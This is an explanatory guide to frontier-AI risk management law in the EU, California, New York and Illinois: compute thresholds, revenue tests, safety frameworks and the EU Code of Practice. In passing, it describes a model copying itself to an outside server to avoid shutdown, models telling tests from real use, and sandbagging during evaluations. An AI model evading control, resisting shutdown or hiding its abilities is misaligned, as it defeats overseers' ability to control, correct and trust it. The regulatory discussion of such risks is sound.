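# Risk management rules for frontier AI across jurisdictions and how binding they are

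## What a risk management regime is and what makes it binding

Risk management rules for frontier AI are the laws, codes and agreements through which governments require or ask developers of the most capable AI models to work out what severe harm those models could cause and keep it within limits. Most of the rules are new. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Rules in New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, states that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026 and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. A developer that operates worldwide therefore faces statutes, voluntary codes and government pressure at once, and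 whether a rule is called mandatory or voluntary doesn't reliably show how binding it is.

### Companies, models and harms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. Lawmakers have no agreed way to measure capability, so they mostly go by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model.

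A developer is a company that trains a model and makes it available. EU law calls it a provider. The AI Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, also apply that term to a company that has someone else build a model and then markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that runs a customer chatbot on another company's model. The frontier rules fall mostly on developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

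The three US state laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the Californian statute, defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few specified actions by the model.

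The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, for example by coaching someone with no laboratory training through the production of a pathogen. The second is committing a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight. CSIS reports that Anthropic's Mythos model, released to a restricted group in April 2026, could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. An unsupervised AI agent that used such flaws to shut down a payments network would fit the definition once the damage passed a billion dollars. If a criminal directed each step, the same attack would not fit this part of the definition. This gap matters because the evidence that Bengio and colleagues gather is of criminals and state-linked groups using AI to assist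 their own operations. The third is evading the control of the developer or user, as when a model copies itself to an outside server to avoid being shut down.

The state laws exclude harm caused by information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and they do not count a fall in a company's share price as damage.

The EU's term, systemic risk, is broader. Article 3 defines it as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no threshold for casualties or monetary damage. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, as the American laws do, and adds harmful manipulation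 and threats to fundamental rights. A model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone could therefore pose a systemic risk under EU law but not a catastrophic risk under California law.

### The risk management cycle

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and managing risk means repeating a cycle of steps. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to how developers can meet the Act's duties, describes this cycle most fully. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) summarises the steps, which are easiest to follow through an example.

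Suppose a developer has trained a model with strong skills in biology. The developer first identifies the risk, which under the Code means writing out scenarios, such as a novice spending several weeks using the model to plan how to make a pathogen. Staff then ask the model expert-level questions, and red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weak points, try to get round its refusals. The developer uses the results to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release and, where security allows, a version of the model with minimal guardrails. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still contain the dangerous knowledge, which someone could extract with a clever prompt or a stolen copy.

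The developer then compares the result with a limit it must have stated beforehand, for instance that the model must not give a novice real help beyond what textbooks and search engines offer. Signatories of the Code, whose text the Future of Life Institute publishes, commit to deciding on this basis whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model. If the risk exceeds the limit, the developer withholds or restricts the model, reduces the risk and assesses it again. It might filter material on pathogens out of the training data, limit who gets access, or train the model to refuse more reliably. After release, it monitors user feedback and security breaches for signs that its estimate was wrong. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page, part of the Act's official explanation, describes evaluation before a model first goes on the market and continuous assessment after that.

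Real cases are less clear, mostly when developers compare test results with the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Whether such a result crosses the threshold is a judgement, and both the Code and SB 53 leave the developer to define the threshold. Measurement is also getting harder because, as Bengio and colleagues find, models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

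### Five questions about how binding a rule is

A rule can prescribe this whole cycle and still change little about what a company does. Five questions help show how much force a rule has.

1. Is it law? A statute binds every company within its scope, while a code or an agreement binds only those that sign. The two can merge. SB 53 obliges a large developer to comply with the safety framework that it wrote and published itself, so, as METR points out, the company's own commitments become legally enforceable.

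2. Is the duty specific? Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe that one has occurred. A court can check that against a calendar. The AI Act's central duty, in the text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, is to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", and two competent lawyers could disagree about whether a short internal memo does so.

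3. Does anyone outside the company check? Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, complains that enforcement in California will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That is a little too strong, since developers must also send the state incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. But those documents are the developer's own account of itself.

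4. Does a breach cost more than it gains? What matters is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, set against the value of, say, releasing a month before a rival. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in its "large" category. In the EU the ceiling, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives it, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Lost customers and damaged reputation come on top and are harder to price.

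5. Can the company or the government easily withdraw? A developer under SB 53 may rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. Governments can retreat as well. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order with a signature, and SB 53 itself gives way wherever federal law preempts it, that is, displaces it.

### When the answers diverge

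A rule can be law before a regulator can penalise those who break it. The AI Act's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is law, and no developer can opt out of it while selling a covered model in the EU. But ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, a copy of the amended text, shows that the duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, while the article on fines was delayed. For a year, a developer could breach the Act with an inadequate assessment and face no fine from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. That changed on 2 August 2026. The Office can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty itself is still as broad as before. The Code supplies the detail, but developers don't have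 to sign it. Meta has declined to sign, METR notes, and must show the AI Office by other adequate means that it complies.

The US federal approach is nearly the reverse. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release under agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, but no statute requires developers to sign one. The White House briefly explored mandating government review of the most capable models, but an executive order of June 2026 kept pre-release access voluntary. On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, for people who were not US citizens. Anthropic already had a testing agreement, so the directive was almost certainly not a punishment for refusing one. But it showed every developer that the government could close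 off much of a model's market without a new law, which gives companies reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to cooperate.

The AI Act is much stronger on the first question. The voluntary American arrangement does surprisingly well on outside checking, because government testers get access to the model before the public does, whereas CSIS observes that the text of the AI Act does not mandate third-party evaluation. The American arrangement is weak on the fifth question, because its force depends on one administration's attitude and developers cannot know in advance what they will gain by cooperating.

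### From Executive Order 14110 to the laws of 2026

The first American attempt at binding rules for frontier AI was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed federal agencies to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, using a compute threshold that later state bills adopted. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months later.

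In 2024, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which would have put duties on AI developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down completely. The bill faced strong industry opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report stressed transparency. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed that advice. A California State Assembly analysis described it as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

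New York also needed two bills, though its governor signed both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 with a memorandum objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed the second, a set of amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois copied most of the same text in July 2026 and added a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other two laws requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

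CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed while those that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53's own findings support this, noting that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, as many had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On that reading, the state laws mainly made existing duties harder to abandon quietly and added few new ones. That is a gain on the fifth question more than on the second.

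Europe legislated earlier and more broadly, passing the AI Act in 2024. In Asia, Kyrychenko and colleagues list China's interim measures on generative AI services and South Korea's Basic Act on AI among the binding texts. They also list Japan's business guidelines. The entries below give the position in the EU and the United States in December 2026. The Illinois entries come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enrolled text of SB 315.

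| Regime | Legal status | Date of effect | Supervisor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding regulation | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | AI Office | ai-act-law.eu; European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; one way to show compliance with the Act | August 2025 for signatories | AI Office | METR |
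| California SB 53 | State statute | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | AGORA; date from Goodwin |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues | New York State Senate; date from Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | Disclosure statement from 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General sues | Illinois General Assembly |
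| US federal testing agreements | Voluntary | No common date; five developers had signed by June 2026 | CAISI carries out the tests | CSIS |

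## Working out which laws cover a model and its developer

Whether a law covers a model and its developer usually depends on the model's training compute and, in the American states, on the revenue of the developer and its corporate group in the previous calendar year. The EU's risk management duties start at 10^25 operations, and those in California, New York and Illinois start at 10^26. South Korea's law also uses training compute, while coverage in China depends mostly on whether a service is offered to the public.

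### Estimating training compute

Developers seldom publish their training compute, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of training text can get close with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the chunks of text it processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error takes about four more. If the developer trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

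Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, the formula uses the number of active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total the developer advertises.

A model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens has an estimated training compute of 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25, which is a fifth above the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. A model with one trillion active parameters and 30 trillion tokens comes to 6 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^13), or 1.8 × 10^26, which is above both.

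The formula is accurate enough to tell these two models apart, but not to settle a case within a few per cent of a threshold. It covers the computing used in the main training run and leaves out much of what is used afterwards. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the better ones, and both steps use computing power. A developer close to a threshold needs its own computing logs to determine which side it is on.

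### The two European lines

The lower European threshold, 10^23 operations, is used to identify general-purpose models. A model above it normally counts as general-purpose under the European Commission's *General FAQ* if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission compares this amount of compute to that used to train a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. The threshold is only indicative. A model above it may not count as general-purpose if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a smaller model may count if it handles many tasks well.

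The developer of a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must provide technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets this test. Developers of models in this category must also assess and mitigate systemic risk. The operation count is cumulative and, according to the Act's recitals, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

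A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the upper threshold or learning that it will. The formula needs only the planned model size and amount of training data, so the two weeks can start before training does. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method used to produce it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

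The developer can use the same notice to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the developer. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so a developer gains nothing by pausing its risk assessment while it waits. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes the result as a waiver, because every company that deploys a model above the 10^25 threshold in the EU is bound unless the AI Office releases it.

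The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

The 10^25 presumption has more legal weight than the 10^23 threshold because it is in the Act itself. The 10^23 threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act but aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer with a model at 2 × 10^23 therefore has more room to contest the model's classification than one with a model at 2 × 10^25.

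### The states' compute line and revenue test

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model in nearly the same words: a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. All three count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A developer can be covered before its model is finished. In AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of such a model and intends to use that much compute.

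The developer's obligations then depend on its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it. A developer with no revenue of its own can therefore count as large if its parent company earns enough. The revenue of an outside investor with a minority stake and no control is not counted.

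New York's legislature first passed a bill that covered companies spending more than $100 million on compute, but Governor Hochul's amendments replaced the spending test with a revenue test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. The change matters for a well-funded start-up, which can spend $1 billion on training long before its revenue reaches $500 million.

A frontier developer below the revenue line has four main duties:

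- When it releases a model, it must publish a short report with the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use and a way to contact the company. The California State Assembly's analysis calls this a "high-level" report.
- It must report critical safety incidents to the state.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- In California and Illinois, it must not retaliate against risk staff who report serious dangers.

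A small developer doesn't have to write a safety framework or publish summaries of its risk assessments. In all three states, the civil penalties for breaking the reporting and honesty duties also apply only to large developers, so a small developer that fails to report an incident has broken the law but faces no fine under the statute. At least in California, though, an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation and recover legal fees.

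The cases below apply these tests to developers that sell in the EU and in all three states, once every duty is in force.

| Training compute | Developer's revenue last year | EU | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | Nothing |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | $200 million | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| 1.8 × 10^26 | $200 million, plus $2 billion at its parent company | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties |
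| 9 × 10^25 | $800 million | Systemic-risk duties | Nothing |
| The same model after further training of 2 × 10^25 | $800 million | Systemic-risk duties | Full duties |

The EU column is the same in every row because the European scope test does not depend on revenue. Companies are most likely to overlook the situations in the last two rows. A model can start below the American threshold and cross it months after release because the developer keeps training it. A change in revenue can also move a company between tiers, even if its models stay the same. A start-up that earns $300 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028.

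### Fine-tuned and distilled models

Most companies that adapt a model stay outside the frontier rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If a medical software firm trains the 1.2 × 10^25-operation model further on a billion tokens of clinical notes, it adds 6 × 10^20 operations, or one 20,000th of the original compute. To become a provider, it would have to use more than 4 × 10^24 operations, which would take nearly seven trillion tokens. A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and new data.

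The modifier often can't know the original model's compute because the developer has kept it secret. In that case, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

The state laws have no such fraction, and their wording leaves some doubt. Suppose the firm had instead adapted the 1.8 × 10^26 model. The definition of a frontier model adds the compute for later fine-tuning to that of the original run, so the firm's version is arguably a frontier model too. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required compute. The firm used almost none of it, so the better reading is that neither law covers the firm. The Illinois definition, in the text published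 by the Illinois General Assembly, is shorter and omits those words, but it also refers to a person who trains a model "using computing power" above the threshold.

It is harder to tell whether these laws cover a distilled model, which a developer makes by training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. Distillation can pass on much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the compute. The New York bill as first passed covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the smaller one cost more than $5 million, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The amended act has no such clause, and neither California nor Illinois has one. A distilled model is a new model rather than a modified old one, so the larger model's training compute probably doesn't count toward its total. In that case, a large developer could release a distilled version of its flagship without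 the transparency report that the flagship needs.

In the EU, the compute used to generate the teacher's answers counts towards the student's total, but it is usually much less than the compute used to train the teacher. Designation is therefore a more reliable way to cover a strong distilled model than the compute threshold.

### Open weights and internal use

None of the three state laws exempts developers who publish a model's weights, the trained values of its parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model. Each law defines deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing its weights.

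The EU partially exempts developers of open models. They need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and architecture, charge nothing for it, and release it under a licence that allows free use, modification and distribution. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, unless the Commission accepts that the model poses no systemic risk.

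The European scheme has a gap for models that a company keeps for itself. The Act applies to providers that place a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. The Commission extends "placing on the market" to cover internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A bank-owned laboratory that screens customers' loan applications with its own unreleased model would fall under the Act. A laboratory that uses its best model only to run experiments on the next one probably would not. If a model writes much of a commercial product's code, a court could rule either way on whether that use is "essential".

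The American laws reach further than the EU's for models used only inside the company. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment, and large developers must send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models than any state law. That is true of released models, because the EU's compute threshold is lower, but California law applies more clearly than EU law to a very large model that never leaves the company.

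### Foreign developers, universities and governments

A developer's home country has little effect on whether the EU AI Act applies. A company in California or Beijing that offers its model to Europeans through a website, a download or a cloud service is a provider under the Act. It must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering the model, unless the open-source exemption applies.

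New York's act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model that New Yorkers can use meets this test wherever its developer is based. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that SB 53 has no territorial clause. This appears to widen the law's reach, but may also make it more vulnerable in court. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, American courts can strike down state laws that burden trade between states too heavily, and the Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law is more likely to survive such a challenge. Illinois requires large developers to file a disclosure statement if they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, but its law has no general territorial clause like New York's.

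New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a public research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no university exemption. A big research university takes in far more than $500 million a year, so it could count as a large frontier developer in California if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. This is hypothetical for now because such a training run is so expensive.

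Some government work is exempt from these laws. New York and Illinois define a person as a nongovernmental body, so a federal laboratory that trained its own model would not be a developer under their laws. All three state laws exclude lawful federal activity from what counts as catastrophic risk. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Selling to the military does not by itself exempt a company from the state laws. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, so a model that a company also sells to the public stays covered.

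### Start dates

Commentaries disagree about when some of these duties begin, so the statutes are the safer guide. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027 as the start date for New York's law, but the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), gives 1 January.

Illinois's start dates are easier to get wrong. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill, puts transparency reporting in 2028. The enacted text delays only the safety framework and the audit until then. The requirements for release reports and incident reports have no later start date, so they apply from when the act takes effect in January 2027. During 2027, a large developer must therefore summarise risk assessments done under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. A company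 that already has a framework for California can presumably use that one.

The AI Act gives developers extra time, until 2 August 2027, to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. In December 2026, a developer may therefore already have to comply for one model, but not yet for another with the same compute that came out a few weeks earlier.

### How good a test is compute?

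A developer can work out how much compute a model's training will use before building it, but can't test the model's abilities that early. A law based on training compute can therefore apply to a developer while it is still training, and a company planning a small model can quickly tell that it isn't covered. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small firms without the law having to define "small".

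SB 53 lists useful criteria for judging a compute threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders would struggle to verify it because they need the parameter and token counts, and the leading closed developers rarely publish either.

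Even counting the models above each compute threshold depends on outside estimates. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI for models up to 2025. Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025, and far fewer above 10^26. Both totals can only have grown since. From 2027, New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will give an official count of companies but not of models.

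The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute measures the effort put into a model rather than the danger it poses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula puts its training compute at 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, although the model competed with some of the best of its day. Training methods also keep improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in a little over three years. Developers can also improve a finished model's results by letting it reason for longer on each question, and none of these laws counts that computation.

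Governor Newsom raised a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones. SB 53 nevertheless kept the 10^26 threshold, though the legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

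How serious this is depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the main worry is abilities that nobody has seen before, those will probably appear first in the largest training runs, which a high compute threshold covers. If the worry is a fixed level of skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, the threshold catches the first models to reach that level but misses more of the later ones each year as the compute needed to reach it falls. As computing power gets cheaper, unremarkable models will also pass 10^25, and their developers will have to notify the Commission and argue for an exemption.

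Compute is a sensible first filter, but it isn't enough on its own. The EU can also designate a dangerous model below its compute threshold and exempt a harmless one above it, and the Commission must adjust the threshold when technology requires it. The three states have no equivalent, so a model at 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside their laws however dangerous it proves. California's Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition to the legislature. New York's regulator can write rules to implement the state's act and ask for more reporting, but the threshold is in the statute, so changing it would almost certainly take another bill.

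## Writing a safety framework and deciding on release

A developer that falls under these laws must write a safety framework describing how it manages severe risks in general, and a report on each new model. If it has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it has also committed to holding back any model whose risks are unacceptable. The state laws contain no such rule. In both the EU and the states, the developer largely decides what level of risk is unacceptable.

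### Article 55 and the choice to sign the Code

The legal starting point in Europe is Article 55 of the AI Act, the European Union's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It gives the developers of these models four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
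- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that could arise from its development, release or use.
- Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The safety framework, risk acceptance criteria and decision on release come from the Code; Article 55 doesn't mention them. A developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the article until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A developer that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to the Code, so a signatory has good evidence of compliance but no guarantee. A developer that follows neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission decides whether they are adequate.

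The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A developer that doesn't sign need not follow the Code's exact steps but still has to address largely the same subjects. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code also informs how the Commission judges companies that haven't signed. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, when the AI Office sent its first requests in August 2026, it expected developers either to have signed or to be complying with the Code's three chapters in another way. The safest course for a non-signatory is probably to go through each measure in the Code and justify any departure.

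By September 2026, the Commission had listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The safety and security chapter matters to only some of them, those with models that pose systemic risk. The chapter's lead drafters assumed that 5 to 15 developers would have to meet its duties.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) had reported it would, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta rejected the whole Code, arguing that it restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). The first list of signatories included no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing a year later. Article 55 binds any of these companies that offers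 a model with systemic risk in the EU.

### The framework under the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the Code's full text on frameworks. A signatory's framework must describe its processes for assessing and mitigating risk, and it must also contain:

- the points at which the company will run quick extra evaluations, for example each time training compute doubles
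- its risk acceptance criteria, the reasons for them, and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how
- who in the company is responsible for what
- how it will update the framework

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike test results, it gives the AI Office some warning of a dangerous capability before any model has it.

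The rules on responsibility are more detailed than the rest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret them, identifies four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In a large company, a board committee might oversee risk management, the head of research might own the risks that research creates, a chief risk officer might monitor them, and an internal auditor might check that the arrangement works. An executive responsible for a launch has an incentive to judge the risks acceptable. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have met the measure on responsibility if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or product development.

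Signatories must review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think it no longer works. The review must assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it. The company must record any departures and the reasons for them, which could make the review useful to an investigator.

### From a list of risks to a decision

Before release, a signatory identifies the model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include environmental damage and concentration of power. These other risks count only if they are specific to the most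 advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This test would exclude most everyday harms from chatbots, because weaker models can cause them just as easily.

For each remaining risk, the signatory writes scenarios and gathers evidence. Some evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews, isn't specific to the model. The rest comes from evaluations. The Code requires evaluators to get at least as much out of the model as the attackers in the scenario could, so a few dozen simple prompts aren't enough if the scenario involves a well-funded criminal group. Evaluators must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

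The signatory then estimates the probability and severity of harm. The Code allows estimates in words or numbers, so "unlikely" combined with "high impact" can be valid. Allowing words is understandable, since nobody has good data on how often AI helps to cause a pandemic. But a regulator can check little in a verbal estimate, because two companies can look at the same test results and choose different words in good faith.

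The company bases its acceptance decision on what the Code calls risk tiers. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers in terms of what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Suppose a company sets its second biology tier at the point where novices using the model complete 50% of the steps in a difficult laboratory procedure, and in testing they complete 46%. The company must include a safety margin for uncertainty, for instance because its testers may not have drawn out everything the model can do. With a margin of ten percentage points, it must treat the model as having reached the second tier.

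A company may still be able to release a model that reaches a tier. It can add the safeguards its framework prescribes for that tier and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. It may release the model, develop it further or use it only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

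### Safeguards and security

The Code gives examples of safeguards against misuse, such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs and opening access in stages, but doesn't prescribe particular ones. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attack and suit the way the company plans to release the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests may be adequate when the model runs on the developer's own servers, but it is much weaker when anyone can download the weights and train the refusals away.

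The Code is far more concrete about theft. A signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A signatory that expects an attack by a foreign intelligence service must plan for that too, although such an attacker is well beyond the minimum.

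The Code then lists measures, such as a register of every stored copy of the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff, and isolating models so they can't copy themselves out. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. These duties don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download, and they end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

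### The model report and the timetable

By the time it releases a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a model report. The central part is a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, including the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold. The report must also describe the safeguards and their limitations, the evaluation results, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and the model's outputs. These can show, for example, whether a model scored low in biology because it knows little or because it kept refusing to answer.

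In most cases the company must also bring in outside evaluators and include any reports they make available.

Suppose a company that has just signed the Code notifies the Commission of its first model with systemic risk on 3 May 2027 and plans to release it on 1 September.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Company approves its framework | 31 May 2027 |
| AI Office gets access to the unredacted framework | 7 June, if the company approved it on 31 May |
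| AI Office gets the model report | 1 September |
| Full model report, if the company may send an interim one first | 22 September |
| Updated report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | About 1 March 2028 |

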